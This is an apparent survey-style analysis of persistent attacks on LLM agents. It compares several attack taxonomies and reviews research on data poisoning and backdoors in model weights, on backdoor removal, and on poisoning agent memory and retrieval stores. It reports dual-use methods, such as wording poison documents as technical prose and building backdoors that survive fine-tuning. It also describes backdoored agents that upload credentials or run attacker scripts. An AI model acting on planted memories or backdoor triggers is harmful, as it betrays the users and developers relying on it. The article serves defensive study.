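An attack can have similar overall success rates on two models with different weaknesses. In online retail, the rate was 34.6% for GLM-5.1 and 28.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. GLM-5.1 stored the content in only 37.0% of attempts, but the attack always worked once a later session loaded it. Llama-3.1-8B stored the content in 96.3% of attempts but acted on it in only 39.6% of the sessions that loaded it. A developer would want to work on how GLM-5.1 handles loaded content and on what Llama-3.1-8B stores.

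Channels that the system always loads delivered the content every time, while channels that depend on a search delivered it about half the time. Most failures occurred because the agent never ran a search. Two stores can therefore hold the same false sentence for the same length of time but pose very different risks, depending on how the system retrieves it.

The objective mattered even more. Attacks that changed a fact succeeded in 73.6% of attempts, compared with 35.5% for those that changed an action and only 6.8% for those that changed a preference. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model readily treats stored information as knowledge but keeps its existing criteria when choosing. The false account number in the supplier example is a changed fact, so it belongs to the group with the highest success rate.

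Each case in the benchmark begins with an adversarial request to the agent, whereas that example begins with a supplier's email that the agent processes. The 41.9% may therefore not carry over to content that arrives indirectly. It is also weak evidence of how long stored content lasts, because nothing happens between the first and second sessions to overwrite, merge or delete it.

Xie and colleagues tested four open-source filters designed to detect injected instructions or unsafe content. The filters caught between 0% and 14.8% of the attacks when the content first arrived, and between 0.4% and 36.2% when it reappeared in a later session. They may have missed attacks partly because a false fact need not look like an instruction. The study does not report false alarms, so an operator cannot judge from these results whether any of the filters is usable.

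This benchmark makes part of Chu's survey out of date. Chu examined ten benchmarks for agent security and found that none tested T3 or T4 attacks, so nobody could measure progress against them. The 486 cases cross a session boundary through stored content, which is the defining feature of T3. However, Chu recommends that such tests include at least five changes of session between planting and harm, and Xie and colleagues use only one.

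His claim was already open to question for T4. He describes BackdoorLLM, one of the papers in his survey, as a benchmark of eight backdoor strategies, and his standard example of a dormant payload is a backdoor in the weights. He included the paper in a survey he restricted to agent security, which weakens the possible reply that it tests models rather than agents. The claim holds up best for drift, the half of T4 that involves no payload.

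### The supplier example under each scheme

The four versions of the supplier example, with its false account number, show how far the schemes diverge.

| Version | Chu | Maloyan and Namiot | Chen and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email that the assistant reads once | Tool execution, T2 | Session context, same session | Outside: no file changes | Outside: ends with the session |
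| Entry in one employee's saved memory | Memory, T3 | Long-term memory, different channel | Memory, addition, about a line, single write | Inside: outside content, agent memory, false fact |
| Page in the shared wiki | Memory, T3 | Nearest fit: long-term memory | Outside: the agent does not make the edit | Doubtful |
| Record in the fine-tuning data | Foundation, T4b if there is a trigger | Outside | Outside | Outside |

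Several entries were judgement calls. The email is in T2 because the employee asks for a summary first and the account number later. If the summary had repeated the false number, the attack would be in T1. In Maloyan and Namiot's taxonomy, the email is an ordinary single-session injection. A strict reader could object that the text enters by email and takes effect in a chat, which would put it in a cell they leave out of scope.

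The saved memory is the only version that falls inside all four schemes, and only if the company's assistant stores it in files on a machine that the user controls, because Chen and colleagues consider no other kind of memory. The same false sentence in a cloud provider's database does the same damage but falls outside their definition.

The wiki page is harder to classify. Chu's T3 requires a write during some session, and an attacker who edits a wiki has no session with the assistant. But he assigns poisoned retrieval documents to the memory layer and T3, which suggests he reads the rule loosely. Xie and colleagues count retrieval stores as persistent state and exclude attackers who can alter that state directly, but they include attackers who plant text in an outside resource that the system later copies into its own store. Whether their taxonomy covers the wiki attack therefore depends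 on whether one regards the wiki as part of the assistant or as an outside source that its indexing software reads.

One of Chu's rules for dormant payloads requires a trigger, and the fine-tuning record may not meet it. A model that gives the wrong number whenever anyone asks about the supplier has no deliberate trigger, unless the question itself counts as one.

Chu gives the employee's memory and the shared wiki page the same label, and Maloyan and Namiot nearly do. The page can mislead many more people, but no scheme records how many users share the altered state. Chu's coordination layer covers spread between agents, and Maloyan and Namiot have a label for attacks that reach the owner's contacts, but neither scheme distinguishes a private store from a shared one.

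### Weights excluded, session context sometimes included

Only Chu covers weights. Maloyan and Namiot treat training-time backdoors as a separate problem, and Chen and colleagues exclude attacks on weights or training. Xie and colleagues don't discuss weights, but their formula excludes them. In it, persistent content affects behaviour by entering the context as p, and weights never appear in the context because they determine how the model responds to it.

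These exclusions are reasonable for papers about deployed agents, and they keep the remaining categories tidy. But because of them, three of the four schemes would not help an investigator who does not yet know whether a false answer came from a store or from the model's weights. The investigator would also need a separate scheme for weights and a way to choose between the two.

The taxonomies agree less on whether session context is persistent state. Chen and colleagues and Xie and colleagues do not count the current conversation as persistent. Maloyan and Namiot list it as one of their five places of persistence, and Chu calls his T2 class "session-persistent". *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) reviews agent security in four layers, none of which is for weights. Its state and persistence layer includes session history, workspace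 files and identity settings.

The disagreement is partly about whether "persistent" means surviving from one turn to the next or from one session to the next. Products also differ, and some services save a conversation and reload it later, which makes it a persistent store. A scheme that puts all session history in one class cannot show whether a particular service keeps that history after the session ends.

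### Attacks with no class, or with several

A taxonomy is exhaustive if every attack has a class, and exclusive if no attack has more than one. Attacks that change nothing are hard to classify by the state they change. Examples are model extraction and membership inference, which means working out whether a particular text was in the training data.

Chu can place extraction in his foundation layer because he classifies attacks by where they operate, not by what they alter. His time classes do not suit extraction, since they measure the delay after planting and this attacker plants nothing. He also calls extraction "persistent", meaning that the attacker keeps up a long campaign of queries. The other schemes can leave extraction out because they define only one family of attacks, but a general taxonomy by state has to cover it. Such a taxonomy could add a class for attacks that leave no change,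 though those attacks would have little in common except that restoring a clean copy of the system does not help.

An attack that passes through several states causes the opposite problem. Chu assigns it to every layer it involves, so a survey of 116 papers has 144 assignments. These assignments can be used to count how often each layer is involved, but not to count attacks. Maloyan and Namiot avoid double counting by labelling only the place from which the attack fires. In their health-check scenario, though, an owner who follows the label and deletes the scheduled job leaves the poisoned note in memory, where a later request could bring it back.

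Xie and colleagues record the attack's route, which suits this kind of attack better, but their description allows only one persistence channel, and the health check used two, memory and then a scheduler. Xie and colleagues could reply that an analyst may describe the attack as two linked passages, each with its own channel. Maloyan and Namiot could likewise keep their label for counting and list the earlier states beside it. Both approaches make the record longer, but an investigator has to find every altered state anyway before the repair is complete.

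Drift is harder, because there may be no malicious item to find. An agent that learns from experience may read mostly one-sided material for months and gradually change its recommendations, even though every note in its memory is accurate. Chu cites simulations in which an agent's behaviour diverged noticeably after about 1,000 interactions, but warns that this is only a rough order of magnitude. He places drift in T4a. The other three schemes exclude it, because they start with content that an attacker supplies or an operation that an attacker induces. Even the slow series of small writes that Chen and colleagues describe consists of separate malicious edits.

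Drift that nobody intended can fairly be excluded as not an attack, but drift can also be deliberate, as when a supplier floods an agent's sources with true but favourable reviews. Chu's T4 category covers this case, but its boundary with T3 is blurred. The change builds up in memory over many sessions, which resembles T3, and it belongs in T4 only because no single entry is harmful. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a defender can delete a false entry but cannot repair a biased collection by removing any one item.

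Finally, an attack may leave its effect in an outside tool. Chu describes an incident in which a compromised server that connected agents to the email service Postmark added a hidden recipient to outgoing messages, so the attacker received copies. The attack changed neither the model's weights nor any memory. Chu assigns the incident to the ecosystem layer. Xie and colleagues include data that connected tools keep, but only if it later returns to the model's context, and the hidden recipient took effect without returning there. Chen and colleagues would exclude the incident because the agent did not edit its own files. The division into weights, persistent stores and ephemeral context also leaves it out, since the model never reads a tool's code.

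One reply is that a corrupted tool is an ordinary software compromise, which existing security catalogues already cover. This applies to the Postmark server, but less well to cases where the model reads what the tool stores. For example, an attacker might induce the assistant to change the supplier's account number in the company's accounting software. If the assistant consults that record before the next payment, the record is a persistent store like any other. If the assistant instead creates a rule that forwards the finance team's email to the attacker, the rule runs without the model, so it would keep running even if someone cleared the assistant's memory or replaced the model.

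## What happens when an attack changes the weights?

In the supplier example, the false account number entered the weights through a fine-tuning record. An attacker can also change the weights by supplying an altered model file, editing the parameters (the individual weights) directly, or disturbing the memory chips of the machine that runs the model.

### Routes into the weights

Outsiders can most easily change a model's weights through its pretraining data, because developers collect much of it from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, enough to poison about 0.27% of one widely used pretraining dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational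 Propaganda* that attackers can also plant text on public discussion pages on other people's websites. Developers filter what they crawl, so a model may not train on the planted text. Graf and colleagues developed a method for estimating whether it gets through.

Fine-tuning datasets are smaller and usually private. Outside contractors often supply them, so an attacker might infiltrate a contractor. Souly and colleagues say there is less research on how practical this is.

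The 2026 paper *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* points out that an attacker who builds and distributes a whole model can poison most or all of the training data, whereas an outsider has to keep the share small to escape notice. A defence that works when 5% of the data is poisoned may therefore fail against a malicious model builder.

Direct editing needs no poisoned dataset. An attacker who can write to the model file changes particular weights so that the model responds to a trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which backdoors installed by editing survived later fine-tuning.

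A memory fault flips bits in the running copy of the weights. Wu and colleagues describe two kinds of defence for deployed models. One makes the model more tolerant of altered weights, and the other computes a signature of the weights so that a later check can detect changes. The check has to cover the running copy because the saved file may be intact. Reloading that file should undo the change, at least until the attacker repeats the attack. Other machines would still be running the correct weights.

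Direct edits, like memory faults, can happen after training, so attacks at different stages can produce the same kind of changed state. A dormant backdoor belongs in Chu's class T4b whichever route the attacker used, but the route still matters for repair. A restart may clear a flipped bit, while a backdoor from pretraining is in every copy of the model that the developer releases.

### How many poisoned examples are enough?

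Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues published a test of this assumption, conducted jointly by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

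The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

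The figure of 250 documents applies to a very simple behaviour. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. It also argues that getting any documents into a training set is a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number needed, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

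In a follow-up from October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more harmful behaviour. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then trained each one on clean data to act as an agent that issues commands to a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time, so the harm could change after deployment while the weights stayed the same.

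When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command for 92.7% of test prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. These rates favor the attacker because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the command. They argue that this is reasonable because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times. In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the less effective trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts.

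Those 2,500 documents were 0.0005% of the data, so 0.1% is roughly 500,000 documents. The attack that reliably hijacked an agent therefore used about 2,000 times as many documents as the attack that produced gibberish. It may have needed fewer, because Hu and colleagues did not test lower rates with the more effective trigger. Their study also does not show whether the number of documents or their share of the data matters, because every model trained on the same amount of text and the two always changed together.

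The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. Some demonstrated the attack as a conversation in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary technical prose. With the more effective trigger, the statements produced the 92.7% success rate, while the demonstrations produced only 3.2%. The statements are also harder to filter out of a dataset, because a plausible technical note is harder to spot than a staged conversation.

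The number of poisoned examples needed to install a backdoor through fine-tuning also varies. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, testing a backdoor that makes an agent call a tool covertly. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when they made up almost half the data, and installation became common from about 1,000. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough for a trigger to unlock harmful answers over 90% of the time. Developers therefore have no single threshold to use as a safety limit.

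Adding clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to install a backdoor alone but install it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. When a model is trained only on poisoned examples, any feature they share could become linked to the bad behaviour. Adding clean examples that match them in everything but the trigger leaves the trigger as the feature that predicts the bad behaviour. A company that trained its assistant on many correctly answered payment questions might therefore help it learn to answer differently when one supplier's name appears.

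### Does later training remove the change?

The best-known evidence on persistence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues applied safety training to their backdoored models. Some of the backdoors survived fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training (training on inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour). The last of these may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers better. The result showed that safety training could fail to remove a backdoor, but it did not measure how often it would fail against backdoors that entered by other routes.

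Souly and colleagues continued pretraining a poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean data. Its backdoor, which switched the output from English to German, slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training batches, but they could not explain the pattern from three cases. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the further training that turns a model into an assistant.

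Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived later training. With the more effective trigger, the attack success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning on clean examples, 91.3% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The backdoor had hardly shown after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format in which the agent issues commands. Clean fine-tuning taught it that format, which made the backdoor usable. A developer who tested the model only before fine-tuning would have missed it.

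Clean fine-tuning helped much more in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which studies a developer who unknowingly trains a tampered third-party model to fix software. When the agent encountered a trigger comment in the code, it uploaded a file of credentials to the attacker.

| Model | As supplied | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
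|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| 7 billion, built to persist | Not given | 74% | 76% |

Each attack success rate after training comes from 100 test cases, so a difference of one or two points means little. Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor in the ordinary versions, and reinforcement learning left the rest in place.

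Zhan and colleagues explain the erosion with an approximation of what one small step of clean training does to the backdoor:

loss after ≈ loss before − η (g_b · g_c)

The backdoor loss measures how poorly the model performs the malicious action when the trigger is present, so a low loss means a strong backdoor. η is the step size, and g_b and g_c are the gradients, or directions of steepest increase, of the backdoor loss and the clean-task loss. If the gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and clean training weakens the backdoor. If they are unrelated, the dot product is near zero and the backdoor stays as it was.

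An attacker who controls the model before release can exploit this. Zhan and colleagues, without seeing the developer's data, trained a backdoor to be strong at the start and to conflict less with ordinary training. The last row of the table shows the result. The developer's benchmark would not have revealed the difference, because the ordinary and persistent versions each solved 9% of the software tasks after all the training.

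Preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, gave conflicting results. It deactivated the backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* but hardly affected the one Hu and colleagues planted, possibly because the first backdoor made the model answer harmful requests, which is close to what preference training discourages, while the second made it run commands, which had little to do with the safety preferences Hu and colleagues trained on. If so, later training helps most when it covers the behaviour the attacker chose, and a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor can't arrange that.

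### What limits the damage

A rare trigger limits how often a backdoor can act. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the less effective trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, in a second attack after deployment. The more effective trigger was a kind of file path that occurs naturally on the intended victim's machine, so the victim's own request supplied it. This trigger also worked with paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents. The supplier's name in the running example would also occur naturally, since any employee who asks about the payment has to mention it.

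The backdoor is also hard to detect because its trigger is rare. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they performed about as well as clean models on tests of general ability. A company could evaluate such a model thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

The number of people at risk depends on which weights changed. Developers can fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the original weights unchanged. Han and colleagues count adapters among the places where a model can store information. If a hosting company keeps a separate adapter for each customer, poisoned data in one customer's fine-tuning set can affect only the people who use that adapter, and switching the adapter off removes the change. Separate adapters no longer protect other customers if the company merges the poisoned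 one into weights they share. They also don't protect against poison in the original model, which every customer uses.

An adapter can carry a backdoor despite its small size. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) used adapters to train backdoors into two 4-billion-parameter models, and the attacks succeeded in about 99% of triggered tests. The paper studied single models rather than a service with many customers, so the limit on reach follows from how adapters work, not from the paper's measurements.

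### Restoring or retraining the model

The simplest repair is to restore a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before the attack. This should work well for a direct edit or a memory fault if the operator has a clean copy and closes the route the attacker used. A company that bought a tampered model has no earlier copy to restore. Kim et al. and Huang et al. both assume a defender in that position, so neither measured restoration.

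Restoring the model takes far more compute when the poison was in the pretraining data. In the gibberish experiments with 250 scattered documents, the backdoor began to appear roughly halfway through training or later. A checkpoint from shortly before then would already have learned from about 100 of the documents. Since 100 documents alone did not install a working backdoor, the developer could perhaps resume from that checkpoint with clean data, but would have to repeat more than half of the pretraining.

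Retraining from scratch without the poisoned documents is, in principle, the most dependable repair. The clean models that Hu and colleagues trained for comparison never issued the malicious command, even when they encountered the trigger. But a developer first has to find nearly all of the poisoned documents. If an attacker planted 2,500 documents and a filter caught 90%, the remaining 250 would still be enough to create the gibberish backdoor. Clarke and colleagues showed that the effect of a poisoned example can depend on the clean examples around it, so checking documents one at a time may not be sufficient.

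### Unlearning when the trigger is known

Unlearning tries to remove a particular behaviour from an existing model at much lower cost. Kim and colleagues compared five methods on a Gemma model and a Qwen model and averaged the results over six backdoors per model. The backdoors made the model insult the user, refuse ordinary requests or insert a secret key into code.

| Repair | Needs the trigger? | Attack success, Gemma | Attack success, Qwen | Ability lost, Gemma | Ability lost, Qwen |
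|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% | −0.8% | −2.0% |
| Fine-tuning on clean answers to triggered prompts | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% | −0.7% | −1.9% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% | 14.8% | 4.5% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% | −1.6% | −3.9% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

A negative loss of ability means the model improved slightly. CROW and BD-VAX are earlier methods that combine fine-tuning with extra steps to suppress backdoors. CROW nearly removed the backdoors from Gemma, but the model's rate of harmful answers then rose by about 20 percentage points.

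The averages obscure a large difference between backdoors. After fine-tuning on triggered prompts, the insult and refusal backdoors worked in at most 1% of tests, but the code backdoors still worked in 84% to 91.5%. The fine-tuning used general instructions, while the code backdoors acted on programming requests. Learning to ignore a trigger in one kind of task evidently did not carry over to another.

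NEEDLE, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, edits the weights without training. It runs the model with and without the trigger and compares the average internal activity at each layer. The difference gives a direction, b, that represents the backdoor. The method then changes W, a matrix through which the layer produces its output:

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

After this edit, the matrix contributes nothing along b. The vector u is the part of b that doesn't overlap with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so the edit doesn't change those directions. This matters because b overlaps considerably with them. In one test on Gemma, removing the backdoor direction without protecting refusals raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 points with the full method.

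NEEDLE was weakest against backdoors that made the model refuse ordinary requests, where up to 15.5% of attacks on Qwen still succeeded. Because the malicious behaviour is a refusal, it is hard to remove while preserving the refusals the model should make. A more serious limitation is that the defender must already know the trigger. Someone who has noticed that payments to one supplier go astray may be able to guess the trigger, but a developer who merely distrusts a downloaded model can't.

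### Unlearning when the trigger is unknown

Huang and colleagues tested an indirect approach for that developer. The defender installs a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping to remove the unknown backdoor too. In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter agent, installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. In other cases, the original trigger set off the defender's harmless response instead. After the model was trained to ignore the known trigger, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

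*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found a similar side effect in a Llama model, where training that targeted one backdoor also removed others. The two studies give some reason for optimism about backdoors with unknown triggers. But the researchers in both studies chose all the backdoors, and Huang and colleagues trained each of theirs to produce a phrase showing that the model had recognised the trigger. Real attackers' backdoors may have less in common with the defender's. Neither study tried the approach on a backdoor built to persist, like the one Zhan and colleagues made.

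Traces may also remain after the behaviour has stopped. Huang and colleagues found signs in a repaired model's internal activity that it still recognised the original trigger, although it completed the user's task normally. Work on image classifiers suggests why this could matter. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) searched poisoned classifiers for other input patterns that set off the same backdoor, then trained the models to ignore the ones it found. For three attacks on a standard set of small images, the success rate stayed above 95%. Image classifiers differ from language agents in many ways, and Huang and colleagues got much better results with the triggers they tested. Even so, a test with the original trigger can't rule out that a different input would still activate the backdoor.

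## What happens when an attack changes a memory, a retrieval index or a skill file?

Unlike changed weights, a changed memory entry, indexed document or skill file has no effect until the system loads or runs it, and even then the model may ignore the text, so an attack can fail long after the attacker has planted the content. Much of the research from 2026 tries to measure at which stage these attacks fail.

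### Writing, retrieving and acting

These attacks have three steps. First, malicious content gets into a store. Later, the system retrieves or loads it into the context while handling some request. Finally, the model acts on it, for example by repeating a false fact or emailing a file to the attacker. If W, R and A stand for these events, the chance that the attack succeeds on a given request is

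P(success) = P(W) × P(R | W) × P(A | W, R)

where the vertical bar means "given". The second factor covers only cases in which the content reached the store, and the third only cases in which it also reached the context.

Suppose the company's assistant saves the supplier's false account number from 80% of the emails that contain it. It retrieves the saved entry for 50% of later questions about the supplier, and it repeats the number in 60% of its answers when the entry is in its context. The attack then succeeds on 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, or 24% of questions, and halving any one of the three rates would halve that figure.

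A rate per question can understate the risk from an entry that stays in memory, because the later steps can repeat. The attacker may send one email, but the employee may ask about the supplier every week. Once the entry is in memory, each question has a 30% chance of a wrong answer (0.5 × 0.6). If the questions were independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer in five would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, and about 67% after allowing for the chance that the assistant never saved the number. The true figure would be lower because real questions are not independent. An assistant that ignores an entry once may well ignore it every time.

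*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* introduces MPBench, a benchmark that measures the writing and retrieval phases separately. The paper identifies four channels through which agents write to memory and nine structural weaknesses that make those channels exploitable. Some weaknesses are in the models and others are in system prompts or the agents' architecture. The paper derives six classes of attack from them. The researchers ran MPBench on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, with each agent's default memory settings. Both agents used the same language model, so differences between them must come from the software around it. Agents designed to write and retrieve more aggressively were easier to exploit.

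Published "attack success rates" refer to different parts of the formula. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) uses the term to mean a successful write when it compares its attacks with MPBench's. The conference abstract of *Hidden in Memory* gives a rate of 60–89% for harmful actions "among successful injections", while the full paper's results count only memories that also reached the context. This difference is small for questions closely related to the planted memory, because they nearly always retrieve it, but would be large for other questions.

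### Who can write to each store

| Store | Who can change it | When the model receives it | What it usually contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user's memory | The user, and anyone whose text the assistant processes | Always in some products, on a match in others | Facts and preferences, sometimes instructions |
| Memory shared by a team | Any user of the agent | Usually on a match | Past questions and answers |
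| Retrieval index | Anyone who can edit a source document | On a match | Facts, sometimes instructions |
| Skill file | The author of the skill, or the agent itself | When a task of that kind starts | Instructions, often with code |
| File left by an earlier task | The agent, following a user or a skill | When a later task opens it | Data, sometimes instructions |

An attacker needs edit permission to change a wiki page, but doesn't need the assistant's help. Few attackers can access an employee's memory database directly, so they usually have to get the assistant to add the entry. *MemPoison* (2026), another benchmark, tests three ways to do this: through user input, tool results, and messages from other agents.

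Some earlier work, such as AgentPoison (2024), skipped this difficulty by assuming that the attacker can insert records directly into the agent's memory or knowledge base. Their results show what a poisoned store can do, but not how often an outsider could poison one.

Several newer studies assume that the attacker can only interact with the system in ordinary ways. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, give the attacker control of a document, web page or similar text that the user asks the assistant to process. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, test an attack called GhostWriter, which arrives as an email or calendar invitation. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is a regular user who asks questions of an agent that uses one memory for all its users.

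Other studies give the attacker some privileged access but don't let them edit the memory. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, the attacker can add documents to the retrieval index, and the agent copies their content into memory. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (Liao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can modify two skill packages before deployment, but not the files that the agent passes between them. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needs only one exchange with the agent, but uses the model's weights to optimise the wording. This is practical when the weights are public, but harder when a commercial service keeps them private.

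### What gets saved

In some products, the model decides what to remember and calls a tool to save it. In others, a separate program extracts memories from the conversation, possibly after the model has replied. Pulipaka and colleagues tested both designs on six models with 700 pairs, each containing a document and a false memory about the user. Of these pairs, 500 targeted the assistant's conversational behaviour, such as its view of the user's tastes, and 200 targeted actions, such as where it uploads files.

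With the memory tool, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about behaviour and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. For false memories aimed at actions, the rates were 91.5% and 6.5%. Every model's rate was lower when a separate program did the saving. An automated search produced the attack text, revising the wording after each failure. A simpler attack placed the false memory in an invented user review. In the behaviour tests, it reached memory in fewer than 5% of cases on the two GPT models and in none on Claude, but in 62% to 79% on the other three models.

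The rates also depend on the product built around the model. Pulipaka and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories when they replaced its usual set-up with one modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. The set-up determines how the model receives documents, how its memory tool works and which text it should treat as untrusted. A developer therefore cannot apply a write rate from one product to another that uses the same model.

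Torres and colleagues adapted five memory systems from the research literature to handle a user's email and calendar. Most of these systems save something from every message, so an attacker can easily get content into memory. Across the five systems and four language models, the agents stored the malicious content in about 98% of tests. The exceptions came from Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform a message before saving it and sometimes lose the harmful part.

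A test of a memory attack needs to check what the agent saved, because it may have saved a warning. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* separates the call to the memory tool from the content the agent stored. GPT-5.6-luna called the tool in all ten test runs but never stored the attacker's email address. Claude Opus 4.8 stored the address in four of ten runs, each time as part of a security warning. A test that only counted tool calls or looked for the address would have wrongly counted some of these runs as successful attacks.

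Stored content may also do harm without being false. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, tested five ways of manipulating how an agent forms memories from its experience:

- specifying the stored content directly
- adding fabricated records to the agent's history
- presenting genuine experiences so that the agent applies a lesson too widely
- changing which experiences the agent keeps
- changing the order in which it combines them

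The study tested six models on 1,016 constructed cases. An attack counted only if the agent behaved correctly both with no memory and with a memory formed under clean conditions. All five manipulations could change the agent's behaviour. Even presenting the same experiences in a different order could change it, depending on how the agent updated its memory.

Pan and colleagues say that their success rates measure how susceptible agents are to such attacks, not how common the attacks are in deployed systems. An outsider would rarely control which experiences an agent keeps, let alone their order.

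### A test on live assistants

Pulipaka and colleagues also took attacks that had already worked in their experiments and ran them by hand on the public web versions of three assistants. The malicious document led ChatGPT (running GPT-5.4) and Claude (running Sonnet 4.6) to save the intended false memory in 24 of 25 cases each, and Kimi in 22 of 25.

This shows that ordinary documents could change the saved memory of deployed products, even when the attacker had no access to the user's account. It does not show how often a new attack would work, because the researchers selected attacks that had worked before. That selection makes a large difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which in the main experiment resisted most attempts to plant memories about actions. The live test also stopped at the first step, so it does not show whether the assistants later acted on the false memories.

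Pulipaka and colleagues cite reports of memory manipulation in realistic settings from security teams at Palo Alto Networks in 2025 and Microsoft in 2026. The reports concern malicious web pages and planted recommendations, which suggests that the method interests people with something to sell as well as those who want to steal data.

### Whether the content comes back

When a system searches a store, it retrieves a given entry only for some questions. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this by placing each false memory among harmless ones, starting a new conversation, and having a separate model choose the relevant memories. The system retrieved the false memory in 90% to 98% of tests when the user's request was related to it, and in 3% to 18% when the request was unrelated.

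Some assistants load every saved memory instead of searching for relevant ones, as ChatGPT does according to the paper. This guarantees that a false memory reaches the context, but the overall risk rises less than one might expect, and mostly for requests unrelated to the attacker's subject. In the tests of GPT-5.4 with memories aimed at actions, related requests already retrieved the memory 98% of the time, so loading everything could raise that rate by only two percentage points. Unrelated requests retrieved it 13% of the time, and the model acted on it in 14% of those cases, for a combined rate of about 2%. Loading everything would raise the combined rate to about 14% if the model treated the memory the same way.

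Attackers who know roughly what a user will ask can word their messages to match those requests. Torres and colleagues rewrote their messages to resemble common kinds of office email, without knowing how the target system searched its memory. Agents running on GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash retrieved the planted memory in about 94% of tests. The same agents saved a standard, unadapted prompt injection about as often, but it changed their behaviour in a later session in at most 16.7% of tests, mainly because they rarely retrieved it. A study that measured only how often agents saved the attack would have missed this difference.

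A planted record is harder to match to questions about a broad subject. Tian and colleagues tried to plant one record that the system would retrieve for many differently worded questions about a topic such as health. In MemoryOS, a memory system also used in the GhostWriter tests, the highest retrieval rate was 35.4%. The highest attack success rate was 76.6%, which apparently counts only cases in which the system retrieved the record. If both figures came from the same configuration, the attack would succeed on about 27% of questions. Tian and colleagues describe retrieval indexes as typically static, whereas an agent's memory grows with each conversation. The planted record therefore appears beside different text each time and may end up deep in a long context, where it has less influence.

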